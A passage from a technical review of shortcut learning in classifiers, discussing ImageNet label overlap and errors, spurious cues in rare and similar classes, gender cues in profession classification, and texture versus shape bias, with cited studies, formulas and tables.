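2. The classifier has only the picture to go on.
3. On new pictures, the classifier chooses between the two labels more accurately than chance.

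The second and third premises imply that the pictures under the two labels differ in some way the classifier can detect. By the first premise, this difference can't be in what defines the object, so it must come from how people collected and labelled the pictures. A classifier that uses the difference has learned a shortcut, because the difference would stop being useful on pictures collected another way.

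The way ImageNet was built makes such differences plausible. As Tsipras and colleagues describe, its creators searched the web for each class's WordNet terms, then asked annotators whether each picture contained the object. The annotators didn't know what the other classes were and never chose between labels. If searches for "sunglass" and "sunglasses" both returned pictures of sunglasses, annotators would have approved both sets, and the search term alone would have determined the label.

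Networks can detect traces of how a collection was made. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) revisits an experiment in which a network had to tell which of three web collections a picture came from. The network was right 84.7% of the time and human experts 45.4%, where guessing would give 33%. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute much of the network's success to the pictures' original resolution, which leaves marks even after resizing. When they grouped the pictures by content, the groups matched the three collections hardly better than chance. These results make the argument's conclusion credible but don't establish it for ImageNet's near-synonyms, where any traces may be fainter because a single project collected both sets of pictures.

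### Tests on near-duplicate labels

The third premise is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it is mixed. Tsipras and colleagues studied pairs of classes where people often accepted both labels for the same picture. Networks did well on some of these pairs, but on others even the best networks had an accuracy below 40%, and none did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart. The researchers attribute the poor performance to search results that mixed the two classes. They also found mistakes in what ImageNet's creators had shown annotators, such as overlapping Wikipedia links for laptop and notebook. The argument gives no reason to suspect a shortcut on pairs where networks perform at chance.

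Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, reached a more worrying result with a different test. They had people review the validation pictures again and approve every label that fitted. They then calculated how well an unbiased "oracle" would do if it knew all the valid labels and picked one at random. For a class with $n$ pictures, where picture $i$ has $m_i$ valid labels, its expected accuracy is

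$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{m_1} + \frac{1}{m_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m_n}\right)$$

If every picture of a laptop also counted as a notebook, the oracle would score 50% on those pictures. The test covered 253 classes on which the oracle scored below 90%, excluding fine-grained animal classes because people often mislabel them. The best networks outperformed the oracle overall, and Beyer and colleagues conclude that these networks had learned biases in the labelling.

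The test does not support so strong a conclusion about near-synonyms. The 253 classes include sunglass and sunglasses, but also objects that merely appear together. The most striking example is "desktop computer", where the oracle scored 29.9% and two networks scored 71.1%. Most of these pictures also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A network could beat the oracle on them by relying on which object is largest or most central. That cue is part of the picture's content and not necessarily a trace of how the picture was collected.

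Accuracy on one class of a pair can also be misleading. A network that labeled every portable computer "notebook" would score 100% on notebooks and 0% on laptops without telling them apart. Training settings can change which label a network gives. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) varied how heavily they cropped the training pictures. Accuracy on "barn spider" was 63% with light cropping and 47% with the heaviest. But when any valid label counted as correct, heavy cropping gave the best result for that class, so the network had mostly changed which valid label it gave.

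A fair test therefore has to use both classes of a pair. Kisel and colleagues published the figures needed for laptop and notebook, from OpenCLIP's answers on the training pictures:

| ImageNet label | Answered "laptop" | Answered "notebook" | Answered something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| Notebook | 17.2% | 65.8% | 17.0% |

With other answers excluded, OpenCLIP chose the matching label for about 45% of the laptops and 79% of the notebooks, an average of 62%. Kisel and colleagues describe this as not far from random guessing, but with roughly 1,300 pictures in each class, it is clearly above 50%. OpenCLIP compares pictures with class names and wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, so it can't have learned the quirks of those labels from ImageNet. It may have learned a difference in how people on the web use the two words, or in the kinds of pictures that accompany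 them.

Kirichenko and colleagues report that networks distinguish the classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses" better than chance, and they attribute this to idiosyncrasies of the labelling. One possible cue is a face. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) describes a classifier that had in effect learned "human face wearing sunglasses" for the class "sunglass". When the face was hidden or missing, it predicted classes such as "shoe shop" or "loudspeaker". This suggests that faces can be a shortcut for recognizing sunglasses in general, but they would help to separate the two labels only if they were more common under one of them.

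### Could the labels really differ?

One could defend the networks by rejecting the first premise and arguing that the labels differ in subtle but real ways. This argument is partly convincing for laptop and notebook. According to Kisel and colleagues, people once used "notebook" for slimmer, less powerful machines, and WordNet still defines it as "a small compact portable computer". If the older pictures reflect that usage, a network that relies on size is using a core feature, and an accuracy of 62% could be legitimate.

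The reply is weaker for sunglasses. WordNet does distinguish "sunglass" from "sunglasses", because it defines "sunglass" as a lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire. But the pictures collected for both classes show sunglasses, so a network can't learn this difference from them.

People's confusion doesn't establish the first premise either. European polecats and domestic ferrets look almost the same to most people, but polecats tend to be more muscular, with darker fur and a clearer white face mask. A network that separates them may have learned these differences. Similar differences could also explain why networks did well on some of the pairs that confused people in the study by Tsipras and colleagues. Researchers need definitions or expert judgement to show that two labels coincide, and new pictures from another source to show that a network relies on traces of how the original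 pictures were collected.

Some overlaps between classes are indisputable. Kisel and colleagues found 797 validation pictures that also appear in the training set, pixel for pixel, under a different label. No feature can separate two identical pictures, so a network that has memorized the training label will get the validation label wrong.

### What experts found in the wildlife classes

Overlap and mislabelling are common among ImageNet's animal classes, and telling related classes apart takes expertise. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) had 20 experts check all 269 wild animal classes in ImageNet-1k and their 13,450 validation pictures. The experts judged that 11.9% of the classes overlapped with another class and that 11.5% had no clear definition. "Meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate classes, for example, although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose.

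They also found that 12.3% of the pictures had the wrong label. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. In 16 classes at least half of the pictures were mislabeled, and in five of those at least 90% were. The worst class was the black-footed ferret, an endangered species, with only 2 of its 50 pictures labeled correctly.

Many of the label errors involve similar animals. In the class "crane", 22% of the pictures showed herons or egrets, including a kind of egret that has its own class. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel four related classes and found that 68% of the mink pictures were correctly labeled, compared with 44% of the weasels, 32% of the polecats and 2% of the black-footed ferrets. Non-experts are more likely to approve a wrong picture when the two animals look alike, so similarity between classes can make the labels less accurate as well as make the task harder.

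Such errors can also create misleading cues. In the 2022 preprint of the audit, Luccioni and Rolnick note that almost all the mislabeled pictures in the black-footed ferret class show domestic ferrets indoors. If the training pictures have the same problem, a network could learn to label a ferret on a carpet as a black-footed ferret. It would fail on the wild animal but still score well on the validation set, where only 2 of the class's 50 pictures show real black-footed ferrets.

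The audit's error rates apply to the validation pictures, and the training pictures may differ. For example, Kisel and colleagues found that the validation pictures for "canoe" show only kayaks, while the training pictures show mainly canoes. Luccioni and Rolnick also left out domestic breeds, so their 12.3% figure doesn't include the dogs.

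## Why rare and similar classes leave room for shortcuts

Classifiers make more mistakes on rare classes and on classes that resemble others. A mistake doesn't show that the classifier used a shortcut, because the classifier may only have favoured a common label. This frequency bias has a different cause and remedy from shortcut learning.

### Frequency bias without a shortcut

Suppose a training set contains 900 huskies and 100 wolves, and a new picture shows an animal whose anatomy is three times as common among wolves as among huskies. Bayes' rule combines this evidence with the class sizes:

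$$P(\text{husky}) = \frac{0.9 \times 1}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3} = 0.75$$

A network that has correctly learned these proportions predicts "husky" with 75% confidence, even though the anatomy points to a wolf and the network has used nothing else in the picture. If wolves also make up a tenth of the animals it classifies in use, this prediction is reasonable, because three out of four animals with this anatomy are huskies. The bias towards "husky" does harm only where wolves are more common than they were in training.

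A shortcut can produce the same output. Now suppose the training set has 500 animals of each kind, with 90% of the wolves on snow and 90% of the huskies on grass. If the same animal appears on grass, its anatomy favours "wolf" by 3 to 1 and the grass favours "husky" by 9 to 1. Together they favour "husky" by 3 to 1, or 75% again. On snow, the model would label the same animal a wolf with 96% confidence.

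Changing the background distinguishes the two cases, because the answer changes only if the network uses the background. Dividing each class's probability by its share of the training set, then rescaling, also distinguishes them. With 900 huskies and 100 wolves, this correction changes the answer from 75% husky to 75% wolf. With 500 of each, the wolf on grass is still labeled a husky.

Low accuracy on rare classes isn't enough to distinguish frequency bias from shortcuts. In *OFBD*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-100-LT, a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes. It correctly classified 65.19% of test pictures in classes with more than 100 training pictures, but only 9.14% in classes with fewer than 20. Both frequency bias and shortcuts could contribute to that gap, as could a simple lack of examples.

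Tests of this kind are also poor at exposing shortcuts. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the usual assumption that the pictures within each class come from the same source in training and testing, and only the class sizes differ. If speedboats usually appear on water in both, water still helps a model recognize them at test time. The only cues that fail are those that happened to fit the few training pictures.

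### The argument

The case for expecting more shortcuts in rare and similar classes runs as follows:

1. Training strengthens any cue that lowers the loss, whether or not the cue defines the class.
2. A handful of examples can't rule out cues that fit them by accident.
3. When two classes are close, the features that define them do less to separate them.
4. Incidental cues therefore carry more weight, relative to core features, in rare classes and in similar ones.

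*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that models that predict a number face a trade-off between avoiding a spurious cue and keeping test loss low on data like the training data. Relying on a spurious cue can thus improve performance until the data change. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes how, once a cue fits most of the examples, the network overfits the few that remain instead of learning the core feature from them.

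Weaker core features can make a shortcut stronger even if the cue itself stays the same. Suppose a background favours the wrong species by 9 to 1. If anatomy favours the right species by 99 to 1, the combined evidence favours the right one by 11 to 1. If the two species are so alike that anatomy favours the right one by only 3 to 1, the combined evidence favours the wrong one by 3 to 1. Even an ideal classifier fitted to the training data would make this mistake once the background stopped matching the class.

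Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability, and a core feature can be weak in either. For example, a small marking that always separates two species of bird is predictive but hard to extract. Rarity and similarity between classes make shortcuts more likely, but not certain. A rare class photographed in varied places may offer no usable shortcut.

### Accidental cues in small classes

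Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, put a number on the problem of small classes. They consider a minority class with $n$ examples and a yes/no feature that has nothing to do with the label, so that each example shows it with probability one half. All $n$ examples agree on the feature if they all show it or all lack it:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ agree}) = 2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}$$

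A feature that is equally likely to be present or absent in each picture has a 1 in 16 chance of being constant across 5 examples, and a 1 in 16,384 chance across 15. If pictures have 1,000 such features, about 62 of them will be constant across 5 wolves by chance. With 15 wolves the expected number is 0.06, so most datasets would contain none.

More examples of the majority class make it less likely that an irrelevant feature separates the classes perfectly. If all 5 wolves face left, about half of the huskies do too, and a rule that calls every left-facing animal a wolf misclassifies those huskies. With 5 wolves and 5 huskies, an irrelevant feature has a 1 in 512 chance of separating the classes perfectly, so about 2 of the 1,000 features would, but with 50 huskies the chance is practically zero.

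But a network can combine features. If 6 of the 62 features that are constant across the wolves are independent, a husky matches the wolves on all six with probability 1 in 64, so the expected number of matches among the 50 huskies is less than one. These six accidental cues would separate the training set almost perfectly but be useless for recognizing new wolves.

The formula assumes that each picture is an independent draw. Suppose 15 wolf pictures come from 5 photo sessions, each in one place. A background feature then has only 5 chances to vary, so the risk is the same as with 5 independent pictures. Wan and colleagues argue that this is typical of rare classes, whose few pictures often share similar surroundings. Even a large majority class also provides little evidence against a cue that few of its pictures contain. Hackstein and Bender give the example of copyright tags, which may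 hardly ever appear in majority pictures.

This argument depends on the number of examples in the small class, not the imbalance ratio. Two classes with 5 pictures each are perfectly balanced but still very vulnerable to accidental cues. The smallest classes in ImageNet-1k have 732 training pictures each, so accidental cues are practically impossible there if the pictures are independent. They are a real risk in ImageNet-LT, where the smallest classes have 5 pictures each.

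Large classes also leave room for shortcuts, because a cue can be rare even in a large class. In a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, an irrelevant word that occurs in 5 reviews has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing only in positive reviews or only in negative ones. Among 10,000 such words, about 625 would look like perfect predictors.

A language model can learn a cue from very few examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on 24,862 film reviews to classify them as positive or negative. They edited some reviews so that one actor's name appeared only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. When 0.3% of the training reviews (about 75) contained these names, inserting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy on them from 84.09% to 54.30%, and inserting the "positive" actor into negative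 reviews lowered it from 69.91% to 33.43%. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review that had a misleading name inserted.

Even when each name appeared in 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label only 80% of the time, misleading names lowered accuracy by 4%. The two classes were the same size throughout, so this is evidence about rare cues, not rare classes.

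### More majority examples help, up to a point

If majority examples contradict accidental cues, adding more of them should reduce shortcuts, even though the classes become less balanced. Hackstein and Bender tested this on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Images from different hospitals differ in colour, so a network can use the hospital as a cue. They took 90% of the minority images from one hospital, but only 10% of the majority images. They then increased the size of the majority class while keeping the minority class at 100 images.

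Accuracy was measured separately for each of the four combinations of class and hospital and then averaged, so a network that relied on the hospital would score badly on two of the four. The average was lowest when the classes were equal in size, and the network partly relied on colour saturation, which reflected the hospital. The average rose when the majority class had moderately more images than the minority class, but fell again when it had 30 times as many.

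The image counts may explain this. With equal classes, only 10 majority images come from the cue hospital. At 30 to 1 there are 300, which gives the network far more evidence that the hospital doesn't determine the class. But in both cases, only 10 minority images come from other hospitals. The researchers also balanced each training batch, so at 30 to 1 the network trains on each minority image about 30 times as often as each majority image. That may make it easier to memorize those 10 exceptions than to learn what they have in common with the other 90 minority images.

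The simulation supports the claim that majority examples can weaken a shortcut. It is weaker evidence about how accidental cues arise, because the researchers planted the cue and never varied the number of minority images. The decline at 30 to 1 may also reflect the general difficulty of training on very unequal classes rather than a return of the shortcut.

Their main experiments did vary the size of the minority class, in Camelyon17 without the hospital cue and in two versions of CelebA. The scores below are F1 scores from networks trained with balanced batches. F1 combines the share of minority examples a classifier finds with the share of its minority predictions that are correct.

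| Task | 100 minority, 1,000 majority | 100 minority, 3,000 majority | 200 minority, 2,000 majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 77.6 | 81.3 | 85.0 |
| Male or not | 80.1 | 82.2 | 88.4 |
| Tissue images | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.7 |

Doubling both classes helped more than tripling the majority in all three tasks, although it added the same number of majority images or fewer. This fits the idea that the minority count matters most. But more data from a class improves a classifier in many ways, and an F1 score can't show whether the improvement came from fewer shortcuts or better knowledge of the class.

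### What networks use in rare classes

Wan and colleagues looked directly for background cues in rare classes by comparing a network trained on the full CIFAR-100 with one trained on CIFAR-100-LT. For each test picture, they computed both networks' class activation maps, which show how much each region contributes to a class's score, and measured how similar the maps were. The maps agreed closely for common classes but much less for rare ones. In one example from a rare class, the network responds to the sea around a speedboat.

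They then computed the unequally trained network's map of each rare-class picture for the common class with the highest predicted probability. This map was more similar to the balanced network's map than the map for the correct, rare class was. The network could apparently locate the object but didn't connect the object's region with the rare label.

Such maps are indirect evidence because the network trained on balanced data may use backgrounds too, and a poorly trained class can have a scattered map without depending on any particular cue. A map also shows which image regions influence a prediction but not which features within them matter, so a map centred on an animal could reflect its anatomy or just the texture of its fur.

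Chen and colleagues measured how much of the training signal came from the background. At each stage of training they added up the gradients on object regions, $G_{\text{object}}$, and on background regions, $G_{\text{background}}$, and computed

$$R = \frac{G_{\text{background}}}{G_{\text{object}} + G_{\text{background}}}$$

The ratio rose during training on classes of unequal size, especially for the rare ones. The average background features of rare classes were also further from those a network learned from the full, balanced dataset. Some of that difference comes from sampling, because the average of 5 independent pictures varies ten times as much as the average of 500, whatever network processes them.

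In their most direct test, the researchers altered the pictures shown to a network trained on ImageNet-LT with a method designed for classes of unequal size. The network classified 40.18% of pictures correctly from the object alone and 20.15% from the background alone, while guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. When the researchers placed objects on other backgrounds, accuracy was 31.21%, about 9 percentage points lower than with no background. This is good evidence that backgrounds influence the network's answers, but the scores cover all the classes together, so they don't show that the influence is greater for rare ones.

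*Class Unbiasing for Generalization in Medical Diagnosis* (2025) compares linear classifiers trained on balanced and imbalanced versions of an artificial two-class dataset. Training on the imbalanced version led to a larger weight on a feature that was useful in training but misleading at test time. The comparison isolates the effect of imbalance, but a linear classifier on artificial data is very different from an image network.

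### Similar professions and gender

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about similar classes from text. It used Bias in Bios, a dataset of about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. It paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Gender was not a separate input, but names and pronouns usually reveal it.

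The training biographies were selected so that a person's gender matched the usual gender of their profession 99% of the time in one set and 80% in another. In the test set it never matched, so every attorney was a woman, for example, and every paralegal was a man. Random guessing would score 50%, and relying entirely on gender would score 0%. The two professions in each pair had equal numbers of training examples, so class size had no effect.

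The researchers measured similarity with DistilBERT, a language model that turns each biography into a list of 768 numbers. They averaged these numbers over up to 300 biographies per profession and calculated the distance between two professions as one minus the cosine similarity of their averages. The distance ranged from 0.0094 for attorney and paralegal to 0.1489 for rapper and nurse among 160 pairs. They tested the five closest and five most distant pairs that had enough biographies. The table gives accuracy with gender reversed, for ordinary training (ERM) and for invariant risk minimization, a method that penalizes cues whose link to the label varies between training sets.

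| Profession pair | Similarity | ERM | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney / paralegal | Close | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Professor / psychologist | Close | 22.5% | 79.6% |
| Chiropractor / psychologist | Close | 33.9% | 77.4% |
| Physician / nurse | Close | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| Chiropractor / nurse | Close | 41.9% | 73.6% |
| Rapper / psychologist | Distant | 39.8% | 79.4% |
| DJ / nurse | Distant | 47.1% | 91.7% |
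| Rapper / nurse | Distant | 52.7% | 87.0% |
| DJ / paralegal | Distant | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| Rapper / paralegal | Distant | 77.3% | 86.9% |

With ERM, the close pairs averaged 28.3% and the distant pairs 58.4%. All five close pairs scored below 50%. Weak profession features alone would only push scores towards the 50% expected from guessing, so the classifier almost certainly followed the misleading gender cue.

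However, the average gap of 30 points depends heavily on paralegals, who appear in the lowest-scoring pair and the two highest-scoring ones. Without those three pairs, the averages are 33.3% for close professions and 46.5% for distant ones, a gap of 13 points. Still, for nurses, psychologists and paralegals alike, every distant partner gave a higher score than every close one.

Grunenwald and colleagues warn that distance doesn't explain everything and that reliance on gender doesn't necessarily rise steadily as professions get closer. Their measure doesn't account for how openly biographies reveal gender or how much they vary within a profession. Those factors may explain why rapper and psychologist, a distant pair, scored lower than chiropractor and nurse.

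Two design choices limit how far the result generalizes. The researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, because the vocabulary of a profession otherwise predicts it so well that a classifier would hardly rely on gender. They also kept DistilBERT frozen and trained only a linear classifier on its output, in which attorneys and paralegals were already nearly indistinguishable. A fully trained network could learn new features that separate the two professions, and might then rely less on gender.

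A supplementary test with six professions from several distinct fields is consistent with the main result. With gender reversed, the classifier still scored 70.6%, and only 25.6% of its answers followed the gender cue. The test used a single training run, and its scores aren't comparable with those for pairs.

The same researchers also weakened the core features while holding the cue constant. They inserted a marker word that usually matched the label, such as "moon" for one class and "sun" for the other, and reversed the match at test time. Before inserting the words, they flipped a growing share of the training labels. The marker words thus stayed as predictive as before, while the rest of the text became less so. ERM's accuracy with the markers reversed fell steeply:

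| Task | No labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news article (four topics) | 80.7% | 64.5% | 41.0% | 30.9% |
| Helpful or unhelpful book review | 41.2% | 24.8% | 11.2% | 6.1% |
| Thriller or romance | 51.6% | 35.0% | 14.9% | 7.5% |

The drop was much smaller, from 87.5% to 78.4% accuracy, in the version of the news task where a hidden common cause linked the marker to the label. The experiment is strong evidence that a classifier relies on a cue when its core features become less reliable. It doesn't show that similar classes have unreliable core features, because flipped labels are a different problem from classes that look alike.

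### What theory adds

Most theory about imbalance and spurious features concerns the imbalance between examples that fit the cue and examples that break it, rather than between common and rare classes. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied why very large models often do badly on the examples that break the cue. They gave each combination of class and cue, called a group, equal weight in training, then varied the size of the model. On CelebA hair colour, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example. With ordinary, unweighted training, models of every size did badly on the worst group.

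Their explanation is that large models favour solutions that require little memorization. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, the cue agrees with the label in 90% of them, so a model that relies on the cue has to memorize the other 300. The core features are noisy, and even the best rule based on them alone would misclassify about 16% of the examples, or 480, so relying on the cue leaves less to memorize. If that rule misclassified only 5%, or 150 examples, relying on the core features would leave less to memorize.

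This simulation comes closest to varying both conditions at once. Sagawa and colleagues varied the share of examples that fit the cue and how informative the cue was relative to the core features. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on the worst group only when both were high, and did better when only half of the examples fit the cue.

The simulation didn't directly vary class rarity or similarity, though. The two classes were always the same size, and the researchers made the cue relatively more informative by reducing its noise while leaving the core features unchanged. Similarity between classes would weaken the core features instead. By the memorization argument, this should have a similar effect to reducing the cue's noise, but the simulation doesn't test that.

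*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that classifiers can learn a shortcut even when the core features aren't weak. In the tasks it studies, the core features predict the label perfectly and a linear classifier can use them. Classifiers still come to rely on a cue that predicts the label only most of the time, for two reasons.

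One reason is geometric. Given enough training, a linear classifier settles on the solution with the smallest weights that still separates every example by a fixed margin. The researchers observed that separating more examples requires larger weights. It can therefore be cheaper to let the cue handle the majority and use small weights on the core features for the exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to separate only the exceptions by core features, divided by the size needed to separate all the examples that way. If the cue takes the values 1 and −1, the weight $w$ on it satisfies

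$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

If the exceptions are few and $r$ is 0.04, the weight on the cue is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then shifts an example's score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify one with the minimum margin of 1. If the exceptions are as hard to separate as the whole dataset, $r$ is 1 and the classifier gives the cue no positive weight.

The other reason is that training is slow to undo early reliance on the cue. If a share $p$ of the examples fits the cue, the first training steps increase its weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, which is 0.8 when 90% of the examples fit and zero when half do. Relative to the core features, this early weight then shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of training time, so going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 units of time only halves the relative weight.

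To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues gave every training picture one copy with a matching cue and one with a conflicting cue. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the conflicting ones 10 to 1. Duplication adds no new information and leaves the geometry unchanged, but networks trained on the duplicated set relied more on the cue, both on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Repeating a pattern can therefore encourage a shortcut even when the dataset contains a counterexample for every picture.

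An attribute can do harm even when it is equally common in both classes. In another of their experiments, most training pictures of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no link between tint and animal. When all the test pictures were green, the network's accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more. They trace the failure to a link between the label and the difference between two colour channels, which nobody looking at the pictures would notice.

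### Balanced data with shortcuts, and imbalance that helps

Networks can learn shortcuts even when no class is rare. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on 3,200 examples split equally between two classes and showed that they can prefer an easily extracted cue to a more reliable one. Rare and similar classes give a network more opportunity to use a cue, but a prominent cue can be enough to cause a shortcut without them.

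*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports that imbalance can instead improve generalization when a spurious correlation is present, provided the network is capable enough. In tasks with two labels, imbalance hurt one-layer networks but could help two-layer ones. In tasks with three labels, two-layer networks almost never generalized when the imbalance ratio matched its random-chance level, succeeding in at most 1 of 30 runs. Moving the ratio in either direction raised the success rate to between 80% and 93% when the shortcut was based on position, but to at most 27% on a harder task where it was based on magnitude. These results come from small networks on narrow tasks, but they count against any general rule that less balanced data produce more shortcuts.

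The claims about rare and similar classes rest on separate evidence. Hackstein and Bender tested the effect of class size without varying how similar the classes were, while Grunenwald and colleagues tested similarity with classes of equal size. To test the combination directly, researchers could plant the same cue in similar and dissimilar pairs of classes, train with either few or many examples of one class in each pair, and reverse the cue at test time. If rarity and similarity reinforce each other, accuracy should fall further for a rare class paired with a similar one than their separate effects would predict.

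The dog breeds in ImageNet-1k are similar but not rare. Each breed has hundreds of training pictures, so it isn't rare in the sense of the $2^{1-n}$ argument. The 120 breeds form 7,140 pairs, and in many of those pairs the two breeds share most of their anatomy. These pairs are comparable to attorneys and paralegals, except that an image network trained from scratch can develop its own features for telling breeds apart.

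## Dog breeds and the reliance on texture

A network that has to tell 120 breeds apart needs features on which breeds differ, and an obvious candidate is the coat. A popular explanation holds that this is why networks trained on ImageNet-1k rely so much on texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur, scales or weave. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, put it forward as a hypothesis: the breeds have similar shapes, so a network would have to separate them by texture. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

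1. Dog breeds differ from one another largely in their coats.
2. Texture therefore lowers the training loss on a large group of classes.
3. Networks share features between classes, so texture features learned for dogs are available for everything else.
4. The network therefore classifies other objects by texture too, even when their shape points to a different class.

If the argument is right, training on a large family of similar classes changes how a network recognizes chairs and bottles as well as dogs.

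### A cat with an elephant's skin

Most evidence about texture bias comes from the cue-conflict test, which Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) introduced in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They took 160 photographs of objects from 16 broad categories, such as cat, chair and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin. They combined these into 1,280 images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

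The researchers translated each network's answers into the 16 categories and left out the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

A score below 50% indicates texture bias. People scored 95.9%, while the four networks in the main comparison scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

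The researchers next replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. The class list still contained all the breeds, so having many breeds doesn't make a network texture-biased if texture carries no information about the label. This result fits the dog explanation and the possibility that texture is informative about nearly everything in ImageNet equally well.

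A second experiment favours the broader explanation. BagNet networks process a picture in small patches and can't use how distant parts fit together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Dogs make up about 12% of the validation pictures, so at least 58 of the 70 points come from other classes. On the repainted pictures, the same kind of network reached only 10.0%.

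Geirhos and colleagues suggest that ImageNet networks may be taking a shortcut, since training does little to make a network learn other features if textures are enough to get the label right.

### What the score leaves out

The cue-conflict score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. In Hermann and colleagues' version of the test, a ResNet-50's answers matched the shape in 11.7% of cases and the texture in 48.4%, which gives a shape bias of 19.5% once the remaining 40% are excluded.

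Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. The problem also occurs in practice. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to detect how far a picture had been rotated, then taught it the ImageNet labels. Its shape bias was 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training. But its predictions matched the shape only slightly more often (14.2% compared with 13.5%), and nearly all the increase came from matching the texture less often (29.8% compared with 48.2%).

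The pictures also bias results towards texture, because style transfer paints the background as well as the object. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, gradually faded the background to white. At each step, they tested whether a network's features for a picture were closer to those for a picture with the same shape or one with the same texture. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape only 2% of the time when the background was fully painted, but slightly more often than by texture when it was white. This test is lenient, since even an untrained ResNet-50 matched mostly by shape, but the background also affects results on other tests. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture substantially raised shape-bias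 scores across 86 networks.

The original scores therefore exaggerate the preference for texture, but some of that preference is real, because people shown the same pictures answered by shape almost every time. The human shape score may also be somewhat too high. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that people chose their answers from icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

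### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened or removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, instead of putting cues in conflict. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid disrupts the overall arrangement, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as ears and wheels. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and to remove colour, they converted the pictures to greyscale. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained on 16 broad categories.

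| Cue suppressed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall arrangement | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

Disrupting local shape hurt the basic network far more than removing texture did. Of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1k, 88.0% also depended more on local shape than on texture. This is the strongest evidence against the common description of ImageNet networks as texture detectors.

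The treatments weren't equally severe, which weakens the comparison. By the researchers' measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture in a picture, whereas the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy further, but it would also have damaged the edges. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. The 88% figure therefore depends on how strongly the researchers suppressed each cue.

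The results for individual classes weakly support the dog argument. With 16 broad categories, the basic network kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing, but with all 1,000 classes the average was only 62%. The corresponding figures for local shape were 28% and 24%, a much smaller difference. Texture thus seems to matter more when the classes are finer. The comparison is imperfect because a network had already recognized most of the pictures for the 16 categories with high confidence.

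Nothing suggests that the 12% of classes that depend at least as much on texture are the same 12% that are dogs. Burgert and colleagues name six examples with unusually high texture reliance, and only one is a dog, the Chesapeake Bay retriever. The others are a rattlesnake, a stingray, an alligator, a bath towel and a mushroom.

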